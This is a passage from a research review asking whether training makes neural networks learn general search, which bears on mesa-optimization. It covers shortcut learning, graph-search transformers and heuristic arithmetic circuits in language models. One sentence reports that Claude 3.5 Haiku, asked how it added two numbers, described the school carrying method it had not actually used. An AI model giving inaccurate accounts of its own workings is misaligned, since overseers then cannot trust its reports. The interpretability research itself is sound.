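Cagnetta and Christensen derive the order of events without fitting any constants. Each document comes from one of D topics, and each topic has a fixed set of word frequencies. The general method counts how often each word has appeared so far, adds one to each count, and predicts each word with probability proportional to its adjusted count. The specialised method infers the document's topic.

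The amount of data needed for the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics, D. The specialised method needs more training tokens than D times the vocabulary size. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that threshold is 16,384 tokens, or 128 documents of 128 tokens each. Doubling the number of topics doubles the threshold, so the network uses the general method for longer. But if new documents from the same topics keep coming, the specialised method always replaces it eventually, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely.

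In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (November 2026) return to regression with an even simpler network. It has one layer, and its attention (the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions) is linear, so they can solve the equations for the whole course of training. With ten weights per task and only 10 training prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training.

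This network has 110 trainable parameters, so 10 prompts are too few to determine most of them. Each prompt also has its own task, so adding tasks also adds data. The result agrees with the other experiments, but it could come from task variety, more examples, or both. Raventós and colleagues separated the two effects and found that, below the threshold, adding data without adding tasks made a network worse at new tasks.

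### Grokking

In grokking, a network switches from memorizing to a general rule late in training. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022, and Sheppard and colleagues later saw it in their division experiment. Kirsch and colleagues measured something similar. For about 35,000 steps, their network's training loss hardly moved, and its performance on new tasks got slightly worse as it picked up small quirks of the training data. Then the loss dropped sharply and the network began to learn from examples. The researchers suggest a connection with grokking, though this isn't a pure case because the network hadn't fitted the training tasks before the drop.

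More tasks made this plateau longer, and some networks were still on it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. However, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical case in which variety speeds training up, because the network first learns what the tasks have in common and can then learn the differences quickly.

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues suggests why grokking and the return to memorizing, two seemingly opposite results, can both happen. In the division problem, a list of memorized answers and the general rule fit the training questions equally well, so ΔL is about zero and they differ only in complexity. In the regression problem, memorizing does better on the training tasks, and long training favours it. For a question-answering model, longer training should therefore favour a general method mainly where stored knowledge of familiar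 question types doesn't answer the training questions better than that method does. The formula doesn't explain why grokking comes so late, but a difference in learning speed might.

### Estimators rather than searches

These experiments are good evidence for part of the coverage argument. The loss did not include new tasks, but networks trained on a sufficiently varied set of tasks could still solve them. In several cases this ability appeared abruptly, as the toy model predicts for a method that helps only once most of it is in place.

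The networks, though, learned to fit a line, copy a label or count words. These are estimators, procedures that calculate an unknown quantity from data. Ridge regression is a direct calculation, like Gauss-Jordan elimination, so it counts as search only in the wide sense, if at all.

The memorizing method is closer to search in the narrower sense, which requires comparing candidates. Its formula scores every stored weight vector against the examples and favours those that fit best. In the regression experiment, more variety in the training tasks therefore moved the network's behaviour away from a method that compares candidates.

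Some researchers have proposed that transformers learn from examples by running gradient descent inside the forward pass, which would bring them closer to being mesa-optimizers. Their hand-built constructions showed that a transformer could do this for regression, but Raventós and colleagues noted in 2023 that more experiments were needed to show that trained networks do. Even if they do, the process might be very simple. The ideal solution for Bai and Huang's network estimates the weights by multiplying each example's inputs by its output, averaging the results and scaling them up, which is the same calculation as a single step of gradient descent from zero. A single step towards a fixed objective involves no choice between plans, and nobody could give it a different kind of goal.

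In their memorizing networks, Gibson and colleagues found an internal vector that identified which rule had produced the sequence. When they replaced it with the vector from a sequence that followed a different rule, the network made its predictions by that other rule. So a network that only retrieves stored rules can still represent the task in a separate place and respond correctly when someone changes it. An experiment that redirects a network by swapping in a new goal is therefore much better evidence of retargetable search if that goal never appeared in training.

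The experiments also provide little evidence about unification, because all the tasks in each training set belong to one family. Raventós and colleagues varied the weights, but every task was regression. The move from digits to clothing is a bigger change, but the network still had to label pictures from examples. Wurgaft and colleagues used separate networks for urns, regression and classification, so no network could use one method for all three.

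## Shortcuts, and training questions built to rule them out

Researchers can't test whether training produces search with a task like fitting a line, which takes no planning. They need questions that seem to require search, such as proving a statement or finding a route. Networks can often answer even these with a shortcut, so much of the work has gone into building questions where shortcuts fail.

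### Hard for people, easy for a network

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network can learn by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, but fails when the examples change systematically. The intended rule still works after such a change.

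Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern. When the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape. The usual test, on examples held back from the training collection, would not have revealed this.

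A shortcut can let a network do well at a task without the expertise the task normally requires. Doctors need years of training to recognise pneumonia on an X-ray. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected it well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

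How hard a question is for people is therefore a poor guide to how much work a network must do to answer it. In the toy model, a shortcut lowers R, the number of bits that a question needs. More data doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts, because many reflect real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass, which persist in datasets orders of magnitude larger.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when only some of the training questions have a shortcut, in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* They made two versions of each question from a standard reading test, one with a shortcut and one without. For example, one question asks who "was named the most influential music girl", and the passage rates Beyoncé the most powerful female musician but also mentions Lisa. A reader has to notice that "most influential music girl" and "most powerful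 female musician" mean the same thing. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a reader can answer by picking the only person in the passage.

As the researchers raised the share of shortcut questions in training from 0 to 90 per cent, the score of a reading network called BiDAF fell from 69 to 55 per cent on the challenging questions but barely changed on the shortcut questions. Some of the fall may come from having fewer challenging questions to train on, since a training set of 6,306 questions with 90 per cent shortcuts contains only about 630 of them. But even with equal numbers of each, the networks did better on the shortcut questions and learned them first. This resembles the competition that Nguyen and Reddy found between copying and recalling, where the part that learns faster leaves little error to train the other.

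### Counting the rules instead of following them

Logic puzzles seem like a better test, because their answers follow strictly from the text. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests BERT, an early language model from Google, on such puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the model has to decide whether the facts and rules prove the query. The puzzles have up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and take up to six steps of reasoning.

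A simple procedure solves all of these questions: apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the results to the facts, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of this procedure. This version made no mistakes, so the network had enough capacity to solve the questions.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on puzzles generated by one of two methods, either of which can produce any puzzle. For rule-first puzzles, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out what these proved. For label-first puzzles, they decided which adjectives would be true and then drew facts and rules to match.

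| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 69.2% |

A model trained on both sources scored high on each. But when the researchers slightly changed the label-first method to give queries more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to 55.2 per cent.

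BERT used the number of rules as one of its cues. In the rule-first data, the query was provable in half of the puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7 per cent of those with 80. This correlation is hard to avoid, because adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cue from most of the data, accuracy on six-step label-first puzzles rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. To do this, they had to generate ten times as many puzzles and discard most of them.

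Removing several cues at once is harder still. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent of queries were provable. The share rose to 97.5 per cent when the average rule length was also fixed, and to 99.1 per cent when the number of rules was also fixed at 58. Balancing that last group alone would require at least 56 times as many puzzles.

BERT is small and old, but the result is a problem for the coverage premise whatever the model. The puzzles vary enormously and hardly any would repeat, yet BERT answered nearly all of them using statistical cues.

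### A shortcut in the answer itself

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives another example, which comes from the way language models train. It uses star-shaped graphs, in which points are joined by arrows to form several arms of equal length leading outwards from a centre. The model receives the arrows in random order, along with the centre and the far end of one arm. It has to write out the points on that arm, starting from the centre.

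Suppose the right answer is 7, 4, 9, 3, 8, where 7 is the centre and 8 is the goal. In ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier points while it learns to predict the next one. Given 4, it can find 9 by looking up the only arrow that leaves 4, and it can find 3 and 8 the same way. Only the choice of 4 requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

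Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn to plan only from its errors on that first choice. To get 4 by working backwards from 8, it needs three correct lookups in a row. If it could try ten operations at each step, only one combination in 1,000 works, and the other 999 don't show which steps were right.

The researchers trained transformers and a network of a different design on 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a wrong first point, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end.

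Yet the task is easy. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the same path in reverse, starting from the goal, even networks trained from scratch learned it, because only one arrow leads into each point.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several small changes to training that also make the forward task learnable. One is to hide some of the correct earlier points, so that the model sometimes has to bridge two or three arrows at once and can practise on shorter versions of the full problem. Frydenlund concludes that the lack of such sub-problems blocks learning, and that a model can learn the task even if nothing prevents the cheat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to predict its next internal state as well as the next token solved close to 100 per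 cent of star graphs. Transformers can therefore do the task, and the failure comes from the training signal.

### Data on which heuristics fail

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest attempt to build questions without shortcuts. Each question gives the network a start, a goal and a list of arrows between points that never form a loop, and the network has to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Many proofs have the same form. "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" is an arrow from one statement to another, and to prove a statement is to find a path to it.

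They measure difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps that a network must search before it can be sure of the next move:

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

- |P| is the number of steps on the path from the start to the goal.
- |Sᵢ| is the number of steps on another path that leaves the start and doesn't meet P again.

If the goal is five steps away and the longest wrong path ends after two, L is 2, because every wrong path has ended by then. L is also 2 if the goal is two steps away and a wrong path continues for five, because the search reaches the goal after two steps.

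Saparov and colleagues compared three kinds of training data. The naive data were random graphs with a random start and goal. These mostly have a look-ahead of 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 points a look-ahead above 6 almost never occurs. The star data were star-shaped graphs whose arms varied in number and length.

For the balanced data, the researchers first chose a look-ahead, with every value equally likely. They built a path of that length to the goal and added wrong paths at least as long. The start would then be the only point with no arrow leading in, and a network could exploit that. To prevent this, they often added a chain of points leading into the start. They then added more points and arrows across the graph so that counting a point's connections would not reveal the answer.

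For each kind of data, the researchers trained a transformer with six layers, each only 16 numbers wide, on 883 million examples. They generated the examples during training and removed any that also appeared in the test. The network trained on naive data often failed at larger look-aheads, including a look-ahead of 5, which it had seen in training. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The one trained on balanced data was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

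Another network was trained on balanced data with look-aheads only up to 12. It could also handle look-aheads of 13 and 14 but nothing larger, so the method it had learned worked only slightly beyond its training range.

Balanced data remove cues found in naive data, but they also contain far more questions with a large look-ahead. Saparov and colleagues attribute the naive network's failure to the shortage of such questions in its training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that removing cues is enough without hard questions. But a shortage of hard questions also lets heuristics succeed, because a shallow rule that solves only the easy questions gets 95 per cent right when 95 per cent are easy.

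### How the trained network searches

To find the method the networks used, the researchers altered individual attention weights and parts of the input on 2,000 test questions, and recorded which changes affected the answer. The trained networks used what the researchers call path-merging on almost all of the questions, while an untrained network showed no sign of it.

In path-merging, the network stores with each point a set of other points that it can reach. At each layer, a point takes the set belonging to a point at the edge of its own set and merges the two. Suppose the start S has two branches, S→A→B→C→D and S→P→Q→R→T, and the goal is D. The sets grow as follows:

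| Stage | From A | From B | From C | From P | From Q | From R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows read | B | C | D | Q | R | T |
| First merge | B, C | C, D | D | Q, R | R, T | T |
| Second merge | B, C, D | C, D | D | Q, R, T | R, T | T |

In the first merge, A adds B's set, which contains C, to its own. In the second, it adds C's set, which contains D. The goal is now in A's set and not in P's, so the right move is A. Each merge can double the distance covered, so m merges can cover up to 2^m steps, and five can cover up to 32. The network can work backwards just as well, storing for each point the points that can reach it.

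The trained networks didn't always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than their training questions required, so nothing in training rewarded the fastest possible growth. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why the network trained on questions of up to 12 steps failed on questions of more than 14.

This is search in the wide sense, and arguably in the narrower one too, since the network explores every branch and selects the one that contains the goal. It is also retargetable within this task, because a new goal in the input produces a new path, even in a graph that was not in its training data.

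Path-merging also answers part of Vendrov's objection about computation. Suppose a graph has a starting point followed by ten stages of three points each, with arrows from every point to all three points in the next stage. There are 59,049 routes through the graph but only 30 points after the start, and path-merging reduces the computation by tracking points instead of routes. This advantage disappears when every route leads somewhere different. The question must also contain a complete map of the graph, whereas someone who asks for advice on a chess move doesn't list every position that could follow.

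### Larger graphs and larger models

For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The share that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the maximum size increased. They then kept the graphs at 31 points or fewer and made the networks larger. Larger networks reached a mediocre level sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get beyond it.

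Networks that wrote out the steps of a search could learn the task with only three or four layers, but they too struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve the task with standard training, though they acknowledged that much larger models might be different.

Later experiments mostly support the view that using larger models alone does not solve the problem. Frydenlund's fixes for the star task also worked less well as the graphs grew. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested much larger models on star graphs, asking only for the first point on the correct arm. They trained each model on a single depth, so it never saw easier examples.

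A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look ahead three steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 managed five after further training. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4 further. Without writing anything down, it managed five steps when given only instructions and seven when the prompt included worked examples. Larger size did more to increase the number of arms a model could handle than the number of steps it could look ahead. These tests date from April 2026, before Astra, whose looped layers might raise the limit.

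Models trained directly on graphs beyond the limit, with six, seven or eight steps, never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on graphs of five steps or fewer could solve some of those same longer graphs. In this case, the models learned a method that worked on harder questions only by training on easier ones.

Xu and colleagues use this to explain why models failed in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment but succeeded on balanced data. The balanced data mixed graphs of every look-ahead, so a network could learn one step of the method on easy graphs and then learn to repeat it. Xu and colleagues also taught models to write out the path backwards from the goal, and these models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

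The kind of graph matters as well. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained networks to predict whether a route joined two points in a fixed graph, without including the graph in the question. They then tested the networks on new pairs of points from the same graph. Larger models did better when the graph was a grid, but not when it consisted of many separate chains.

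Each point on a grid has coordinates and every arrow leads towards higher ones, so a route between two points exists exactly when no coordinate has to decrease. A network that learns the coordinates can answer by comparing them once. Roy and Saparov suspected that this makes grids easy for transformers. If so, extra size helped most on a task that didn't require search.

### Questions beyond the network's reach

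Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain how questions that are too hard can favour a heuristic. Their networks take a whole graph as input and predict which pairs of points have a route between them. A two-layer transformer was almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 points, but it got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-point chains.

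Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and showed that it learns a mixture of two methods. One follows connections through the graph. The other counts each point's connections and guesses that two well-connected points are probably connected to each other. That guess is usually right in a random graph but wrong when the two points are in separate clusters.

Each layer can join three stretches of route, so with L layers the first method can follow routes of up to 3^L steps, or nine steps with two layers. If a training graph contains a route of ten steps, the two-layer method wrongly finds no connection. The heuristic may still give the right answer, so training strengthens it.

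In a graph within the limit, the first method is right and the heuristic sometimes predicts a connection that doesn't exist, so training weakens the heuristic. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs with routes of nine steps or fewer, the ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the separate chains. Including a small proportion of longer routes in the training data did little harm.

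Training graphs can also be too easy. One-layer networks can handle routes of up to three steps, but they learned a method that worked for only two when their training data had no longer routes. The best training data included routes as long as the network could handle, but none longer.

### What more layers can add

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extend the mathematics to networks that write out their search. They study depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then steps back and tries another branch. The written text records which points the network has visited. They prove that, for any k of 3 or more, a k-layer transformer can also check before each move whether the goal is within a horizon of

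1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. The first layer records the arrows and the second collects each point's neighbours. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered, and the last layer chooses the move.

| Layers | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 10 | 129 |

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The experiments on larger graphs suggest that training often doesn't. The check also doesn't guarantee the shortest route, because the network may take any branch from which the goal is close enough.

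Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce plain depth-first search in a two-layer network. One part of the second layer generates candidate moves to unvisited points, and another generates candidate moves back. The training data consist of one small graph, with its points relabelled in every possible way, and a written search that enters several dead ends and leaves each one. Training on this single pattern brings the error toward zero on every graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, the method eventually gave a correct move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

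However, Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second in advance, and they trained the network on data that included each step of a search. Their loss therefore directly rewards searching, whereas the 2019 argument is about a loss that depends only on the answers.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that case, with training that depends on how often the network succeeds. The network becomes almost perfect on trees with one level of branches, but its success rate on deeper trees falls exponentially with depth. Further training on two-level trees, with most of the network frozen, is enough to produce a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. The extra level helped because it was the first on which the network's existing method failed.

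### Which questions select for search

These results support a narrower version of the coverage premise. Search appeared when the available heuristics gave wrong answers often enough to matter and the network could learn to search from questions within its reach. Harder questions helped only insofar as they created those conditions. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs required planning, but the networks trained on them learned to guess. Ye and colleagues found that training on routes beyond a network's limit strengthened the heuristic.

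Nobody builds a language model's training data to these specifications. Web text and exam questions are full of cues, and Zhang and colleagues found that even a logic puzzle with no real-world content contains too many to remove. But such data also contain easy and hard versions of many problems, the mixture that let small networks learn path-merging. Developers who train models by reinforcement learning on hard problems can also choose questions near the limit of a model's ability.

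This evidence gives little support to the premise of unification. Saparov and colleagues repeated their experiment with the arrows written as English sentences, and the results were similar. But they trained separate networks from scratch on the sentences, so the experiment can't show whether one network would use the same path-merging for a list of arrows and for a proof in English.

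## What language models gain as they grow

The graph networks each learned a single task from questions built for it, whereas language models learn thousands of tasks from ordinary text. If the argument for unified search is right, larger models trained on more text should rely less on narrow rules and more on a general procedure. Several groups have looked inside language models to see what methods they use, mostly on arithmetic and rhyming verse. Some studied models of only one size, which can show what a model does but not what changes as models grow, while others compared sizes.

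### Arithmetic with narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a compact procedure like the one schoolchildren learn. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions) and GPT-J on questions such as "226 − 68 =". Each model had to answer in a single forward pass. Most of the detailed results come from Llama3-8B, and the other models gave similar ones.

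The researchers used patching to find the components that mattered. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with its output on another question, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer moved from 158 towards 38, the component mattered. The components that passed this test form a circuit, which alone accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance.

In the circuit, a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information between positions) bring the two numbers and the operator to the "=" sign. Neurons in the second half of the network's 32 layers then build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough.

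Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the numbers. One neuron active on 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to just one of the numbers, such as one that is active when the first is even, and often prepare information for later layers. The table shows how such rules can combine to give an exact answer. The first rule is real and the other two are invented. Each rule gives one point to every answer it favours.

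| Rule | 148 | 158 | 159 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No rule identifies 158 on its own, but 158 gets the highest total. In the real network, the contributions vary in strength and far more neurons take part.

An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to some type of rule. The standard was fairly loose, because a neuron passed if the questions that activated it overlapped by more than 0.6 with those the rule covered. The researchers got stronger evidence by switching off every neuron of one type. Accuracy on the questions that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other questions. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because several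 unrelated rules support each answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that when the model got a question wrong, its rules had together given the right answer less support. They had suspected that too few rules covered these questions, but the questions had slightly more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right.

The earliest saved copy of Pythia that was good at arithmetic, from training step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on these rules. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The model showed no sign of the late switch to a general method that occurs in grokking.

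This counts against the compression and simplicity-bias premises, since a short method exists and training didn't find it. But these models receive a number like 226 as one token, not as the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models given single digits might work differently.

Later work has found more order among the rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, across many models and several ways of splitting numbers into tokens, and argues that this goes beyond heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model. So the arithmetic circuits may be more organized than "bag" suggests, but nothing in them resembles comparing alternatives. Llama3-70B, which has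 nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, still used the rules.

### One rule in many places

A narrow rule can have wide uses. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online series on the inner workings of neural networks. They described the model in terms of features, internal patterns of activity that each represent one recognisable thing, such as a word or a type of sum.

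To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised table for the last digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

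The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that had no plus sign. In one case the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add 39 minutes to a starting time.

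Kumar and colleagues had conjectured, based on their picture-drawing networks, that a large model might have separate mechanisms for arithmetic in different subjects. In at least this case, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same mechanism across subjects, but that mechanism was an entry in an addition table. Training can therefore merge machinery across very different kinds of question without producing a search, so evidence of sharing is not by itself evidence for the unification premise.

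In the Transformer Circuits Thread study's one comparison with a smaller model, researchers translated paragraphs from English into French and Chinese and measured how many features were active in both versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. They could also take the features for "antonym" from an English prompt, swap in those for "synonym", and get a synonym in French or Chinese. These results are the best evidence here that models become more unified in some way as they grow, although they concern the meanings of words and come from only two models.

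### A rule for each part of the board

Othello-GPT is a transformer of the kind used for language models, but it reads a list of moves in the board game Othello instead of text and predicts which moves are legal next. It has 25 million parameters and eight layers. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Earlier researchers had found that the network keeps an internal record of who holds each square. In 2024 another team tried to find out how it calculates that record.

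If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the mistake. The neuron also doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

The team found similar narrow rules for legal moves. There are 1,036 disc patterns that make some move legal, and in three of the middle layers, single neurons matched 75 per cent of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a short general algorithm, but their best guess was that it had only a bag of heuristics.

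An ordinary program would need only a few lines of code to keep a copy of the board, update it after each move and check every square for trapped lines. A commenter doubted that a transformer of this size could do anything like that. Suppose the network finishes its record of the board after move 20 in layer 5. Its first five layers can't use that record to work out the board after move 21, because each layer reads only from the layer below. Layer 6 can, but by then the network should already have finished the record for move 21. It has to work from half-finished records, which suits rules that are usually but not always right.

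Checking for a pattern at any position on the board might not save space either, because the network would have to repeat the check for every square within the same pass, using separate neurons each time. So Othello-GPT is weaker evidence against the simplicity-bias premise than it first appears, since the short program may not be short when implemented in a transformer. The network may also be larger than Othello requires, leaving plenty of room for rules. The researchers suggested training networks of different sizes to see whether smaller ones learned something more algorithmic.

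### Growth as a longer list of skills

If language models consist largely of separate skills, growth might simply add more of them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model meant to explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

They call each skill or piece of knowledge a quantum. A network either has it or doesn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. The model ranks the skills by how often they help with a prediction. The skill of rank k helps on a fraction pₖ of the text, where

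pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

and α is a positive constant. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies, a network that has learned the first n skills has an avoidable loss of

Lₙ − L∞ ∝ n^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain if the network had every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, so the loss falls with size at the same rate as it does with n.

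Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, doubling the number of skills would remove only 5.6 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills. Each new skill is rarer than the last, so it reduces the loss by less.

Rare skills also require more data. Suppose a network must see 100 examples to learn a skill. If one piece of text in a million requires that skill, the network must see about 100 million pieces. For a skill ten times rarer, it must see a billion. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this to explain why making a network larger helps less when new text is limited, because repeating old text doesn't add rare skills.

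Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular digits in a string of 100. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The error on each subtask dropped suddenly, but the average error fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), the loss on a few tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if several skills contribute to each prediction, but Michaud and colleagues admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by which parameters they depended on. Some groups were recognisable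 skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08.

This picture of growth leaves room for search, because a quantum can be an algorithm as well as a fact or a rule. A general search would help with many kinds of question, so the model implies that a network should learn it early. That conclusion is doubtful because the model assumes that all skills are the same size and independent of each other. A search might need far more parameters than a fact, and it depends on other knowledge, such as what each option leads to.

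Later research has mostly questioned the theory's assumption that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for leaving out how skills build on one another, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A very useful search could therefore still appear late in training, after the model had learned its components. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

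The theory also assumes that networks keep what they have already learned as they grow. Michaud and colleagues note that growth might completely change what networks learn instead of adding to it. The argument for unified search predicts such a change, and measurements of loss can't show whether it happens.

### Whether heuristics could be all there is

A 2024 blog post, *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, goes further and proposes that we can usefully describe everything a neural network does as a combination of heuristics, and that growth mostly means learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them. It suggests that each quantum in the quantization model is either a new heuristic or a new connection between two old ones.

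In the post, "heuristic" has a broader meaning than it has had so far in this report. It covers any simple, local function that a network learns from data, including a logical operation or a lookup, and the output of one heuristic can feed into the next. So the author doesn't deny that language models search or plan, but expects heuristics to carry out the search. The path-merging networks of Saparov and colleagues would fit this description, since each merge is a simple operation and together the merges find routes through new graphs.

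The author names two weaknesses. First, researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, so the published evidence will overstate how common rules are. This applies to the arithmetic study too, because people chose which types of rule to look for. Second, a large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation, so some versions of the hypothesis can't be wrong.

A reader argued for the second point with the example of logic gates. Each gate is simple, but you can know that a computer is made of gates and still know almost nothing about what it does. Another reader suggested making the hypothesis testable by limiting how the heuristics combine, for instance by requiring each to depend on fewer than five in the layer below. The author preferred to do more experiments before choosing a limit.

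The discussion also covered an experiment with shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online. A model that had only memorised common cases should do best at 13, while one that counted along the alphabet step by step should do best at small shifts. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it did better on small shifts but also had a peak at 13. One reader took this as evidence that the model used a general method alongside memorised ones. The author replied that repeatedly applying a heuristic for moving one letter forward would give the same result.

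Under the wide meaning, both descriptions fit, so it can't distinguish between them. The post doesn't settle whether the parts form one procedure that works for a new goal, which is the disagreement that matters for unified search.

### Planning for a word that comes later

Rhyme gives researchers a simple way to look for goals inside a model. Someone writing the second line of a couplet can either choose the last word first and build the line towards it, or write freely and look for a rhyme at the end.

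The Transformer Circuits Thread study found the first method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the time the model ended its line with the inserted word, even where it didn't rhyme.

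This is a small example of a retargetable process, because the researchers changed only the planned word and the model wrote a new line to fit it. It may even be search in the narrower sense, since the model had two candidate words available. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and the goal was always the last word of a line.

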